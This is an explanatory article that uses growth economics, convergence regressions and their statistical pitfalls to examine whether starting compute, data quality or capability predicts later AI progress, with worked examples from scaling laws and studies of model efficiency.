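# How starting compute, data quality and capability predict later AI progress

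## What it means for a starting level to predict later progress

Researchers usually explain progress in artificial intelligence by growth in computing, data and the number of people working on it. A separate question is whether the starting level predicts how much improvement follows. The starting level is the amount of compute, data quality or capability that an AI system, a developer or the whole field has when measurement begins. Training compute, or compute for short, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Economists have asked the same question about countries since the 1950s. Being poor might make a country grow faster than a rich one, make it grow slower, or have no effect on its growth.

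How starting level relates to later progress determines whether an early lead in AI lasts, widens or fades. A lead is temporary if those who start behind tend to improve faster, but small early differences compound if a high start speeds later improvement. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on the gap between expensive proprietary models and cheaper open ones, points out that heavy spending has let a handful of companies offer capabilities that nobody else can. If the gap shrinks, capabilities now at the frontier (the most capable models available at a given date) would spread widely, and governments might need the compliance of many actors, or enforcement through the hardware itself, to regulate them. The same paper calls the evidence on which way the gap is moving sparse and ambivalent.

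### Levels, gains and rates

Suppose developer A starts with 4 units of compute and developer B with 1, and both multiply their compute by five every year. After one year A has 20 units and B has 5; after two years A has 100 and B has 25. A always has four times as much compute as B. B also stays about 10 months behind A, because a quantity that grows fivefold a year takes ln 4 / ln 5 = 0.86 years to quadruple. The absolute difference, however, grows from 3 units at the start to 15 after one year and 75 after two.

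A slightly faster growth rate would erase A's fourfold lead, but slowly. If B multiplied its compute by six each year while A continued at five, the ratio between them would shrink by a factor of 1.2 a year, and A's lead would be gone after ln 4 / ln 1.2, or about 7.6 years. By then each developer would be using more than 800,000 times the compute B started with.

Calling one developer "ahead" often conflates three claims, not all of which hold in this example. When both grow fivefold, A's higher start predicts a higher later level, since A has more compute at every date. It also predicts a larger gain, meaning the difference between a later value and the starting value on one stated scale. A adds 16 units in the first year and B adds 4. It does not predict a higher rate of gain, because the two grow at the same rate. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples,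 the gains are equal too, so a claim about gains means little without a stated scale.

Catch-up, which economists call convergence, means that developers that start lower gain more later. B's sixfold growth looks like catch-up, but one pair of developers is not enough to establish it. B may have grown faster because it started lower, perhaps by copying what A had already worked out. It may also have found richer investors, in which case the growth of its inputs explains its progress and its starting level is irrelevant. Distinguishing these explanations requires many cases and a regression of later growth on starting level, which has its own pitfalls.

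*Level effect* can mean nearly opposite things in the study of AI and in economics. Applied to AI progress, it means any influence of a starting level on later progress. Economists use it for a one-off shift in output that leaves growth unchanged. In *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, Lucas (1988) contrasted such level effects with "growth effects", which alter the long-run growth rate. He gave the example of an inefficiency that costs a country 5% of its output, which he thought enormous. If the country removes it over ten years, annual growth rises by half a percentage point for that decade and then returns to its earlier rate. A's permanent fourfold advantage over B, with both growing fivefold, resembles the economists' level effect. It is not a level effect in the AI sense, because A's higher starting level does not change its growth rate.

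### Three answers from the economics of growth

The best-known argument that low starters grow faster rests on diminishing returns. Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), described an economy that saves a fixed share of its output and invests it in capital, such as machines and buildings. Each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before. The same saving rate therefore buys a country with few machines a larger percentage increase in its stock. In the notation of a doctoral textbook chapter, *The Solow model*, with a constant workforce and constant technology:

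growth rate of k = s · f(k)/k − δ

Here k is capital per worker, f(k) is output per worker, s is the share of output saved, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Diminishing returns make f(k)/k fall as k rises, so the growth rate also falls until investment only replaces the capital that wears out.

In a hypothetical example, output per worker is the square root of capital per worker, both countries save and invest 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. A country with 1 unit of capital per worker produces 1 unit of output, invests 0.20 and loses 0.05, so its capital grows by 15%. A country with 4 units produces 2, invests 0.40 and loses 0.20, so its capital grows by 5%. Both eventually approach 16 units of capital per worker. In the first year, the country that starts with more capital adds more of it (0.20 units against 0.15), but its capital grows at a third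 of the rate.

Saving more raises the income level at which a country settles but not its long-run growth rate, which equals the rate of technical progress in the version of the model with improving technology. A country below its long-run path grows faster than that rate for a while, and one above it grows more slowly.

The prediction holds only if countries share the same saving rate and technology. Otherwise they head for different equilibria, and a poor country may already be close to its own. The prediction also depends on the shape of returns. Solow drew a production curve with three possible equilibria, in which an economy that starts below the middle one settles at the lowest. Economists call this a poverty trap, although *The Solow model* notes that research has not found increasing returns large enough to produce one. The prediction did not fit the world as Lucas saw it in the 1980s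 either. He expected almost no correlation between countries' incomes and their growth rates, with the poorest countries growing slowest and middle-income countries fastest.

A high start can speed growth if the thing a country has plenty of helps it to learn. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, argued that education works in this way. They took their evidence from American agriculture, where better-educated farmers adopted new techniques earlier. Such farmers could read the journals and tell promising ideas from unpromising ones, while a less educated farmer was prudent to wait until the technique had paid off for somebody else. Their equation is:

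dA/dt = Φ(h) · [T(t) − A(t)]

In this model, a country uses technology at level A, and the best technology that existing knowledge would allow is at level T. Each year the country closes a fraction Φ(h) of the gap T − A, where h is its average level of education and Φ(h) rises with h. The growth rate of A is therefore Φ(h) · (T − A)/A.

In this equation, a higher starting level of education raises growth, while a higher starting level of technology lowers it because less remains to adopt. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) noted in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* that this second effect resembles Solow's convergence, but it arises because a country that is behind has more to copy, whatever its returns to capital. Whether a high starting level helps therefore depends on whether it is a level of education or of technology.

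Education's boost to growth is also temporary. Suppose the best available technology improves by 2% a year, and two countries both start at half its level. If Φ(h) is 0.08 in the educated country and 0.02 in the other, the first grows at 8% and the second at 2%. As the educated country catches up, it has less left to adopt, and its growth slows until it also reaches 2%, with the country at 80% of the frontier. The other country stays at half. Education therefore predicts faster growth for some years and a permanently higher level. In general, the lasting gap, (T − A)/A, equals the frontier's growth rate divided by Φ(h). If the frontier stood still, any country with some education would eventually close the gap completely, and extra schooling would bring no lasting benefit.

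Benhabib and Spiegel examined a variant in which being far behind the leader itself slows adoption, as it might when the newest methods suit only countries that already resemble the leader. A country below some threshold of education then falls behind without limit. They fitted an equation that allowed for both variants to 84 countries over 1960–1995, and the results supported this one. They estimated the threshold at an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960. Of the 27 countries below it, 22 had slower productivity growth than the United States over the next 35 years. Benhabib and Spiegel did not regard this as a formal test, since they had estimated the threshold from the same countries. The paper was also a preliminary draft.

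Finally, the starting level may have no effect on the growth rate. If output in Solow's model is proportional to capital instead of showing diminishing returns, then f(k) = a · k for some constant a, and the growth rate is s · a − δ, which does not depend on k. Two countries that differ only in their starting capital then stay the same percentage apart, like developers A and B when both grow fivefold. According to the textbook chapter, this is implausible for machines and buildings, because labour earns about two thirds of income from production. Human skill, which Lucas proposed, is a better candidate. He assumed that a given percentage increase in skill takes the same effort at any skill level, partly because each generation begins from what the previous one knew. An economy that starts poorer would then stay permanently poorer than one that starts richer, though both would grow at the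 same long-run rate. Lucas conjectured, but did not prove, how economies reach that long-run growth.

These models differ in how hard the next percentage improvement becomes as the level rises, and in whether others' progress can be copied. Both can be measured in AI, although developers differ from countries in ways that limit the comparison.

### The three units in which AI researchers ask the question

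The smallest unit that can have a starting level is a single model in training. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Researchers usually measure success at this stage by the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers then train the resulting base model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers compare models before and after this further training on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The starting level is the base model's score, and the gain is how much SFT or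 RL raises it.

Whether a weaker model is catching up can depend on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose one base model solves 60% of a benchmark's problems and another solves 90%, and RL raises them to 80% and 95%. The weaker model gains 20 points and the stronger one 5, so the gap between their scores narrows sharply. But both halve their failure rates, from 40% to 20% and from 10% to 5%, so in proportional terms neither improves faster. The choice between loss and benchmark scores also matters, because different kinds of compute affect them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* recounts that models trained with more compute reach a lower loss, and that letting a model reason for longer when it answers improves its success on benchmark tasks. A developer with little training compute can therefore get part of the improvement in benchmark scores by letting its model reason for longer.

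Comparing developers, a larger unit, comes closest to the economists' comparison of countries. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, modelled developers that divide their investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. In their theory, diminishing returns can crowd developers together at the top, much as diminishing returns to capital draw countries together in Solow's model. They also examined data from LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers, and OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Developers improved more in the categories where they lagged their competitors, and the frontier grew more crowded, but developers kept advantages in particular categories. In Nelson and Phelps's equation, too, the laggard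 improves faster while a gap persists, so larger gains in weak categories need not end in equality.

To study the field as a whole, researchers track the most capable models over time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that for six years, model capability has improved predictably with the compute and data used in training. This pattern links compute and data to later capability, but it doesn't show whether the capability already reached makes the next improvement easier or harder, because all three have risen together and there is only one history to examine.

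The field as a whole also has nobody ahead of it to copy. A lagging developer can improve by copying the best known methods, but copying advances the frontier only if it leads to something new. Nelson and Phelps took the frontier's growth rate as given. That assumption is reasonable for a country that imports its techniques, but it means their model can't be used to test whether capable AI speeds up further AI progress. Such a test needs an equation for how new ideas are produced, one that explains the frontier's growth rate instead of assuming it.

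## How the effect of a starting level is tested

Economists test for catch-up by fitting a straight line through many countries' starting incomes and their later growth. The same regression works for AI models or developers:

gain = a + b × starting level + controls + error

Here a is the gain common to all developers, the controls are other influences on progress, such as growth in compute, and the error is the part of the gain that the equation doesn't explain. The slope b is the extra gain that goes with each extra point at the start. If two developers with the same controls start 10 points apart, the regression predicts a later gap of 10 × (1 + b) points. A slope of 0.2 widens the gap to 12 points, a slope of zero leaves it at 10, and a slope of −0.2 narrows it to 8. At −1 the gap closes, and below −1 the developer that started behind ends up ahead.

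When gain is regressed on starting level, a slope between −1 and 0 means that a higher start predicts a higher later level but a smaller gain. The rate of gain also depends on how much time or compute each gain took. Economists usually measure all countries over the same years, so a country with a larger gain in log income also has a higher growth rate. AI developers release models at irregular intervals, so a larger gain may only reflect more time between releases.

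### Catch-up with and without controls

William Baumol opened the modern debate in 1986 by regressing growth on starting income alone, as Pesaran and Smith recount in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026). Robert Barro in 1991 and Mankiw, Romer and Weil, in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth* (1992), added controls for what determines a country's long-run income. Across 98 countries between 1960 and 1985, Mankiw, Romer and Weil found a slope of +0.09 with no controls, and concluded that poor countries had no tendency to grow faster. The slope fell to −0.14 when they controlled for investment and population growth, and to −0.29 when they also controlled for secondary schooling, which means that poorer countries tended to grow faster than richer ones that were similar in these respects.

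Without controls, the regression tests for unconditional catch-up, in which those who start behind gain more. With controls, it tests for conditional catch-up, in which they gain more than others with the same investment, population growth and schooling. As in Solow's model, a country can show conditional catch-up and remain poor if its own long-run income is low. In *Convergence and Modernization Revisited*, Barro (2012) put the usual conditional rate at about 2% of the remaining gap a year, which would halve a gap in 35 years. He added that many poor countries might not catch up at all unless their institutions and education improved. Economists still disagree about unconditional catch-up. Kremer, Willis and You (2022) found it in data since 2000, but Pesaran and Smith dispute their method.

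The distinction also applies to AI, where a developer can show conditional catch-up while falling further behind the leader. Suppose the conditional slope is −0.2 and a developer starts 10 points behind. Its low start alone should narrow the gap to 8 points. But if its compute grows more slowly than the leader's, and this widens the gap by 5 points, the developer ends 13 points behind.

### Luck in the starting score

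A benchmark score is partly luck, and luck alone can produce a negative slope. Suppose a model's first score is its true ability s plus noise e. Its second score is s + c + e′, where c is an improvement that every model shares and e′ is fresh noise. The measured gain is then c + e′ − e. A lucky first test raises the starting score and lowers the gain by the same amount, so the two move in opposite directions even though every model truly improved by c. The slope of a regression is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the predictor, which here gives:

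b = −var(e) / [var(s) + var(e)]

The false slope is minus the noise variance divided by the total variance. If true ability has a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has one of 10, the slope is −100 / (400 + 100), or −0.2. A model that first scores 25 points below average is expected to have a true ability only 20 points below. Its next score will tend to be 5 points closer to the average without any real catch-up. A test of 25 fresh questions produces this much noise for a model with a true success rate of 50%.

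If there is also real catch-up, the measured slope in this example is 0.8 times the true slope, minus 0.2, so noise pulls the estimate towards −1. De Long (1988) made this point about national incomes in *Have Productivity Levels Converged?* He examined 22 countries from 1870 to 1979 under different assumptions about the error in estimates of 1870 incomes. Assuming no error, he found a large negative slope. When he assumed an error as large as the unexplained variation in growth, the relationship vanished, and with a still larger error it turned positive.

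Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Francis Galton noticed that, on average, tall fathers had sons shorter than themselves, and tall sons had fathers shorter than themselves. In *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, Friedman (1992) complained that distinguished economists were still mistaking this effect for convergence. He recalled Harold Hotelling's 1933 review of *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*, which had grouped firms by their first-year results and reported that the groups drew closer together over time. Hotelling replied that if the same firms had been grouped by their final-year results, the groups would have moved apart.

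Friedman applied Hotelling's check to 16 industrialised countries by plotting their growth against productivity in the final year instead of the first. In the example above, noise alone would give a slope of −0.2 against the first year and +0.2 against the final year. Friedman left out Japan and the United States, which clearly converged, and found only a weak positive relationship among the rest. He took this as some support for convergence, since noise alone should have produced a stronger positive relationship. *Galton's Fallacy and Economic Convergence* (Cannon and Duck, 2000) later defended this use of final levels against a critic.

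Hotelling's preferred test was whether the spread between individual firms shrinks over time. Economists call this sigma convergence, and call a negative slope beta convergence. The slope can be negative without the spread shrinking, even when every measurement is perfect. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 20 points and the true slope is −0.2, so that old differences shrink to 16 points. If new successes and failures, unrelated to the old differences, add variation of 12 points, the spread returns to 20, because 16² + 12² = 20². *Galton's Fallacy and Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis* (Quah, 1993) objected to the growth regression on the grounds that a negative slope is compatible with a distribution of incomes that never changes. Testing for a shrinking spread also has a weakness, which Friedman credited Moses Abramovitz with pointing out. If later data are more accurate than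 earlier data, the measured spread falls even when the real one does not.

AI researchers can retest a starting model, an option economic historians lack. They can score each model on two separate sets of questions, then use one score as the starting level and the other to calculate the gain. Luck in the first score then doesn't affect the calculated gain, so it no longer creates a false slope between starting level and gain.

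### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

A model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points, so measuring progress in percentage points favors a finding that weaker models catch up. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, have no upper limit. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, a gain of 23 points, but raises 90% only to 96%, a gain of 6 points. If two models start at these levels and each gains one unit, the slope of gain against starting level is zero in log-odds but about −0.43 in percentage points.

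The opposite happens near the floor. One unit of log-odds takes a model from 2% to about 5%, a far smaller gain in percentage points than that of the model that started at 50%. Equal gains in log-odds therefore look like catch-up on an easy benchmark and like a widening lead on a hard one. Converting equal percentage-point gains to log-odds misleads in the same way. A rise of 5 points equals 0.20 units from 50% and 0.75 units from 90%, so the stronger model appears to be pulling away.

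Percentage points work better for predicting how many more tasks a model will complete, and log-odds work better for studying its underlying ability. However, log-odds magnify noise near 0% and 100%, and are infinite at exactly those scores. A catch-up result is much more reliable if it holds on both scales.

Ratings on the LM Arena leaderboard behave like log-odds. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one that the higher-rated model wins, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average rating of the competing models rose by 245 points, but the share of votes declaring both answers bad hardly changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%. That share rose steadily for the same pairs of unchanged models, which suggests that voters had become harder to please. Approval rates from different dates are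 therefore not on the same scale, even when voters are asked the same question.

### Developers observed over a short period

Developers differ in lasting ways that are hard to measure, such as the skill of their researchers. Studies often account for these differences with fixed effects, which give each developer its own constant in the regression. Islam (1995) introduced country fixed effects to the convergence debate and estimated faster conditional catch-up than earlier studies had.

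Some of that extra speed can be an artefact. With fixed effects, the regression compares each developer's starting level only with that developer's own average over the period. If a developer has just two scores and the first is above their average, the second must be below it. An unusually high score therefore seems to be followed by a return to normal, even if the developer's scores change at random. The distortion shrinks as the number of scores grows, because each score then has less influence on the average.

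This is Nickell bias, after the economist Stephen Nickell, who worked out its size in 1981. *Real-time Monitoring of Economic Shocks using Company Websites* (2025) gives his approximation:

bias ≈ −(1 + ρ) / (T − 1)

Here T is the number of periods, and ρ is the share of a starting difference that survives from one period to the next, which equals 1 + b. If the true slope is −0.1, ρ is 0.9. With 10 periods, the bias is then about −0.2, so the estimated slope is near −0.3, three times the true one. *Back to Feedback* (2025) explains that adding more units, here developers, does not remove the bias, but doubling the number of periods roughly halves it.

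Those extra periods have to come from a longer history. Barro noted that cutting the same 40 years into shorter intervals leaves the bias in the annual rate of catch-up almost unchanged. In data on 80 countries since the 1960s, he found conditional catch-up of 1.7% a year without country effects and 4.5% with them. The rate rose to 8% when he gave each country separate constants for the first and second halves of the period. He regarded the higher figures as misleading. Nickell's formula implies that a true rate of 2% would appear as 9% in a 40-year record and as 3.8% even in a 139-year record.

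Pesaran and Smith emphasise errors in the opposite direction. If countries benefit unequally from new technology, their long-run growth rates differ, and a regression with fixed effects that assumes a common trend understates how quickly each country returns to its own path. Using data on 157 countries from 1950 to 2019, they estimated speeds of 0.3% to 0.6% a year from simple regressions, about 3% with fixed effects, and about 11% with a method that allows trends to differ. The 11% figure measures how fast a country returns to its own path, and because those paths need not meet, it doesn't imply that poor countries are rapidly catching up with rich ones.

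Records in AI are far shorter. Raman and colleagues applied a regression with fixed effects to two and a half years of leaderboard data, and checked separately for regression to the mean. Over so short a period, Nickell bias may exaggerate catch-up while differing trends may conceal it, and it is hard to know in advance whether the net result will be too high or too low.

### Causes shared by the start and the gain

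A third factor may cause both a high start and a large gain. Suppose the true slope is −0.2, but developers with better researchers start higher and improve faster. If each extra 10 points at the start goes with enough extra talent to add 3 points to the gain, a regression that omits talent shows a slope of −0.2 + 0.3, or +0.1. Real catch-up then looks like a growing lead. Mankiw, Romer and Weil warned that permanent differences in countries' productivity would, in the same way, push their own slope towards zero and hide convergence.

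The error can also be in the opposite direction. If low starters tend to have richer investors, leaving funding out of the regression makes gains from that funding look like an effect of the low start.

Adding controls reduces such errors, but nobody has a complete list of the controls needed. Barro describes a study of 67 variables that economists had proposed as influences on growth. Only five had a better than even chance of belonging in the equation. He thought it impossible to identify exactly which variables matter, but he found that estimates of conditional catch-up were not very sensitive to which ones were included.

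Some controls also remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. A developer with a strong model may earn more, spend the revenue on compute and train a stronger successor. If the regression holds compute growth fixed, the estimated effect of the starting level excludes this route. Controlling for compute growth is appropriate for testing whether the starting level matters apart from the growth of inputs, but not for testing whether today's leaders will widen their lead.

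### Failures missing from the data

Baumol's 1986 regression showed strong catch-up among 16 countries since 1870. De Long objected that the historian who compiled the data had chosen countries that were rich by the 1970s, so a country that was poor in 1870 could enter the sample only if it had grown fast. Norway, Canada and Italy were included, while Spain, Argentina and Ireland, which had also looked promising in 1870, were not.

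De Long redrew the sample using only information from the start of the period. He included countries that were at least as rich as Finland in 1870, which removed Japan and added seven others, for a total of 22. Among the original 16 countries, the spread of log incomes in 1979 was 35% of its 1870 value. Among the 22, it was 106%, so there was no convergence.

Developers create a similar gap in the record when they publish only models that turned out well. For example, suppose some models start at 40% and others at 60%, and further training adds 5, 15 or 25 points with equal probability in both groups, so the starting level has no effect on the gain. If developers release only models that reach 60%, every model from the stronger group appears, with an average gain of 15 points, but only those that gained 25 points appear from the weaker group. Among the released models, the gain would seem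 to fall by half a point for each extra point of starting level. A fair test needs data on every training run, including abandoned ones, or at least a list of developers drawn up before their results are known.

### Forking training from saved checkpoints

Machine learning researchers can save a copy of a model, called a checkpoint, at any moment in training. This lets them come close to rerunning a model's history from a different starting level, which economists cannot do with a country's income. To test the effect of starting compute, researchers take an early and a late checkpoint from the same pretraining run. To test data quality, they train two models with equal compute, one on better data and one on worse. They then give both models in each pair the same later training, with identical examples, number of steps and settings, and repeat it several times with different random choices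 to measure how much the results vary by chance.

The researcher sets the starting level in this design, so a developer's talent or funding cannot determine both the start and the gain. If the researcher reports every run, the results include the failures. The design also doesn't require fixed effects, so it avoids Nickell bias. The choice of scale is still a problem. Noise in the starting score is too, but testing each checkpoint on two sets of questions deals with it.

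The claims that a higher starting level leads to a higher final score, a larger total gain and a faster rate of gain need separate measurements. Suppose the weaker checkpoint rises from 20% to 50% during later training and the stronger one rises from 40% to 60%. The stronger checkpoint finishes higher, but the weaker one gains more, both in percentage points and in log-odds. Suppose also that over the last thousand steps the weaker model improved by 1 point and the stronger by 3. The stronger model is then improving faster at the end of training, and with longer training it might also overtake the weaker one in total gain. Researchers therefore need the whole curve of scores, because the first and last scores alone don't show how fast each model was improving at the end.

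It is hard to make checkpoints differ only in their starting level. A late checkpoint is more capable than an early one but has also seen more text, so the experiment estimates the effect of additional pretraining, not of a higher score alone. Identical settings may also suit one checkpoint better than the other. Equal later training leaves the late checkpoint with more total compute, so the result does not show how a developer with a fixed compute budget should divide it between pretraining and later training.

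Nobody can fork a company or the whole field in this way. For developers, the evidence has to come from regressions on the few histories available, and a claim that one of these histories shows an effect of the starting level should survive the following questions:

- Does the claim concern the later level, the gain or the rate of gain, and does it hold in both percentage points and log-odds?
- Did the researchers measure the starting score separately from the gain, or correct for noise in it?
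- Which controls did they use, and could a high start have caused any of them?
- If they used fixed effects, how long a period do the data cover?
- Did they choose the sample before they knew who had succeeded?

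## Starting compute

A developer that trains with more compute than its rivals usually gets a more capable model, so more starting compute predicts higher capability later. Whether it also predicts larger or faster gains depends on the formula that links compute to performance and on whether new methods help large and small developers equally.

### What a power law implies

Researchers describe the link between compute and performance with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a model's loss or score from its compute, size or data. For pretraining loss, the usual form is a power law:

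loss = E + A × C^−α

Here C is training compute and E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute a developer uses because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the loss is reducible. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly it falls as compute grows.

Suppose α is 0.05 and the reducible loss is 1 at one unit of compute. Since 10^−0.05 is 0.891, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining reducible loss, whatever the starting compute. The absolute reduction shrinks, however, from 0.109 for the first tenfold increase to 0.097 for the second and 0.086 for the third.

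If reducible loss follows a power law in compute, whether a developer that starts with less compute appears to catch up depends on whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage terms. For example, two developers with 1 and 100 units of compute might have reducible losses of 1 and 0.794. If both multiply their compute by ten, the gap between their losses narrows from 0.206 to 0.183, which looks like catch-up, but both losses fall by the same percentage, about 11%.

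The result also changes if both developers buy the same number of extra chips instead of growing by the same factor. Nine more units of compute take the first developer from 1 to 10 and lower its loss by 0.109. The same nine units take the second developer from 100 to 109 and lower its loss by 0.003, about a thirtieth as much.

If every developer uses the same methods and a single power law holds, starting compute has no effect on the proportional rate of progress, which depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grows fivefold a year, for example, each developer removes 7.7% of its reducible loss annually.

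### Compute and performance in 809 models

The largest comparison of released models uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, after correcting for random guessing, and calculated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Their regression is:

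log-odds of score = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The period effect captures improvements in method that all developers share, and the developer effect captures a company's lasting efficiency advantage, the "secret sauce" in the paper's title. The residual captures whatever is specific to one model.

The estimated β is 0.79, so a model with ten times the compute tends to score 0.79 log-odds higher than another from the same developer and period. That would raise a score of 10% to about 20%, 50% to 69%, or 90% to 95%.

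The other effects can be converted into equivalent amounts of compute. Models from the last period, which began in July 2024, scored 0.69 log-odds higher than models with equal compute from the first, which ended in September 2023. A tenfold increase in compute raised scores by 0.79 log-odds, so better shared methods had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). By the same calculation, Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times. Efficiency also varied within companies. After adjusting for developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

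Because efficiency varied so much, compute explained only 32% of the differences in performance across all 809 models. At the frontier, however, the paper attributes 80–90% of performance to compute. That share depends on the chosen baseline, so the change between two leading models is easier to interpret. The best model in the first period was Llama 2 70B, at 30.2%, and the best in the last was GPT-4.5, at 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 log-odds. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between them, which by itself predicts a rise of 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, while the residual subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 used its compute relatively inefficiently.

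GPT-4.5's compute figure is an outside estimate, because OpenAI has not published the inputs. If it is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls by 0.79. When Mertens and colleagues dropped the models that relied on such estimates, the best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, and compute contributed 1.5 log-odds, compared with 0.7 for shared progress. Compute was again the largest contributor, but this is only a rough check because the contributions they list do not add up to the change in score.

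All of these results relate models' compute levels to their score levels. Each of the 809 models appears only once in the regression, so it cannot test whether developers that began with more compute went on to improve more. The fitted line also rules out such an effect by assumption, because a developer moving along it gains 0.79 times the logarithm of the growth in its compute, regardless of its starting compute. Mertens and colleagues assumed a straight line because it fits the data well, but a straight line can fit well even if the true relationship bends modestly.

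Among 122 models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with an increase of 1.10 in log-odds in the half with less compute, but only 0.47 in the half with more. If the difference is real, developers that already have a lot of compute gain less from the same proportional increase, even when the gain is measured in log-odds, which have no upper limit.

The difference has other possible explanations. Compute figures are least certain for the largest proprietary models, and noise in a predictor flattens a regression slope. Faulty questions can also keep scores below 100%, which would shrink the differences between the best models. The two slopes are also imprecise because each half contains only 61 models.

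### Methods that are worth more at larger scale

Higher starting compute could instead lead to larger later gains if some new methods help large training runs more than small ones. Researchers measure a new method's value by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase compute to get the same performance with the old method. A method with the same gain at every scale shifts the line relating performance to compute without changing its slope, while a method whose gain grows with scale makes the line steeper.

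Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.05 and a new one has 0.06, and the two perform equally at one unit of compute. To match a model trained by the new method with C units, the old method needs C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2, units. The old method therefore needs C^0.2 times as much compute, which is 10 times as much when C is 10^5 and 100 times as much when C is 10^10.

Suppose two developers, one with 10^5 units of compute and the other with 10^10, adopt the new method on the same day without buying more compute. The smaller developer's reducible loss falls by 11%, from 0.562 to 0.501, while the larger developer's falls by 21%, from 0.316 to 0.251. In this example, more starting compute predicts a larger proportional gain.

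The difference does not last. After both developers have switched, each tenfold increase in compute removes 13% of the reducible loss for both. The larger developer got a bigger one-off improvement, which economists would call a level effect, but its growth rate relative to the smaller developer's is no higher than before. Starting compute speeds progress for longer only if scale-dependent methods keep arriving. If a third method raised the exponent to 0.07, the larger developer's lead, measured in compute under the original method, would have grown from 10^5-fold to 10^7-fold over the two changes. Yet the gap between the two developers' reducible losses would have barely changed, from 0.246 to 0.250 and then 0.247.

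### Experiments on scale dependence

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such methods by training small language models of several designs. The oldest was the LSTM, which reads text in order and carries a running memory forward. They compared it with the Transformer, introduced in 2017, which lets each token draw directly on all earlier ones. They trained both on the same web text at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They then fitted a power law to the lowest loss each design reached at each level of compute.

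In the revised version of the paper, the exponent is 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. When extended to the larger training runs of 2017, the fitted curves give the Transformer an advantage of about 77-fold.

Most later improvements showed no such pattern. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components of the modern Transformer with early versions, the exponent barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089. Changes to components such as activation functions, normalisation and optimisers mostly gave less than twofold gains, which overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the switch from the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement at small scale, but the changes together gave 7.9-fold.

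Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent advance, a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found, in work known as Chinchilla, that size and data should grow equally. The older advice does little harm in small runs, but it leaves large models with far too little text. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the newer rule improves compute efficiency about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7-fold at 10^23. This calculation assumes that developers followed each recommendation in turn, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

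Gundlach and colleagues then combined their estimates and extended them to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 was 3,360-fold. The switch to early Transformers contributed 352-fold, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. The first two, whose benefits depend on scale, made up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the same advances might give only about a 20-fold improvement.

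This is the most direct evidence that a level of compute can predict a later gain, because the methods are the same and only the scale differs. Large developers gained far more in compute-equivalent terms, but the size of their advantage depends on how the gain is measured. The fitted curves imply that replacing an LSTM with a modern Transformer lowers the loss by about 0.56 at both 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP. That reduction is 17% of the reducible loss in the small run and 42% in the large one.

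Scale dependence also makes a single old invention look like continuing progress. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing as developers train larger models, even if nobody improves the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical series of increasingly large models that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network is active for each token. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary Transformers, so measured against them it doesn't grow at all.

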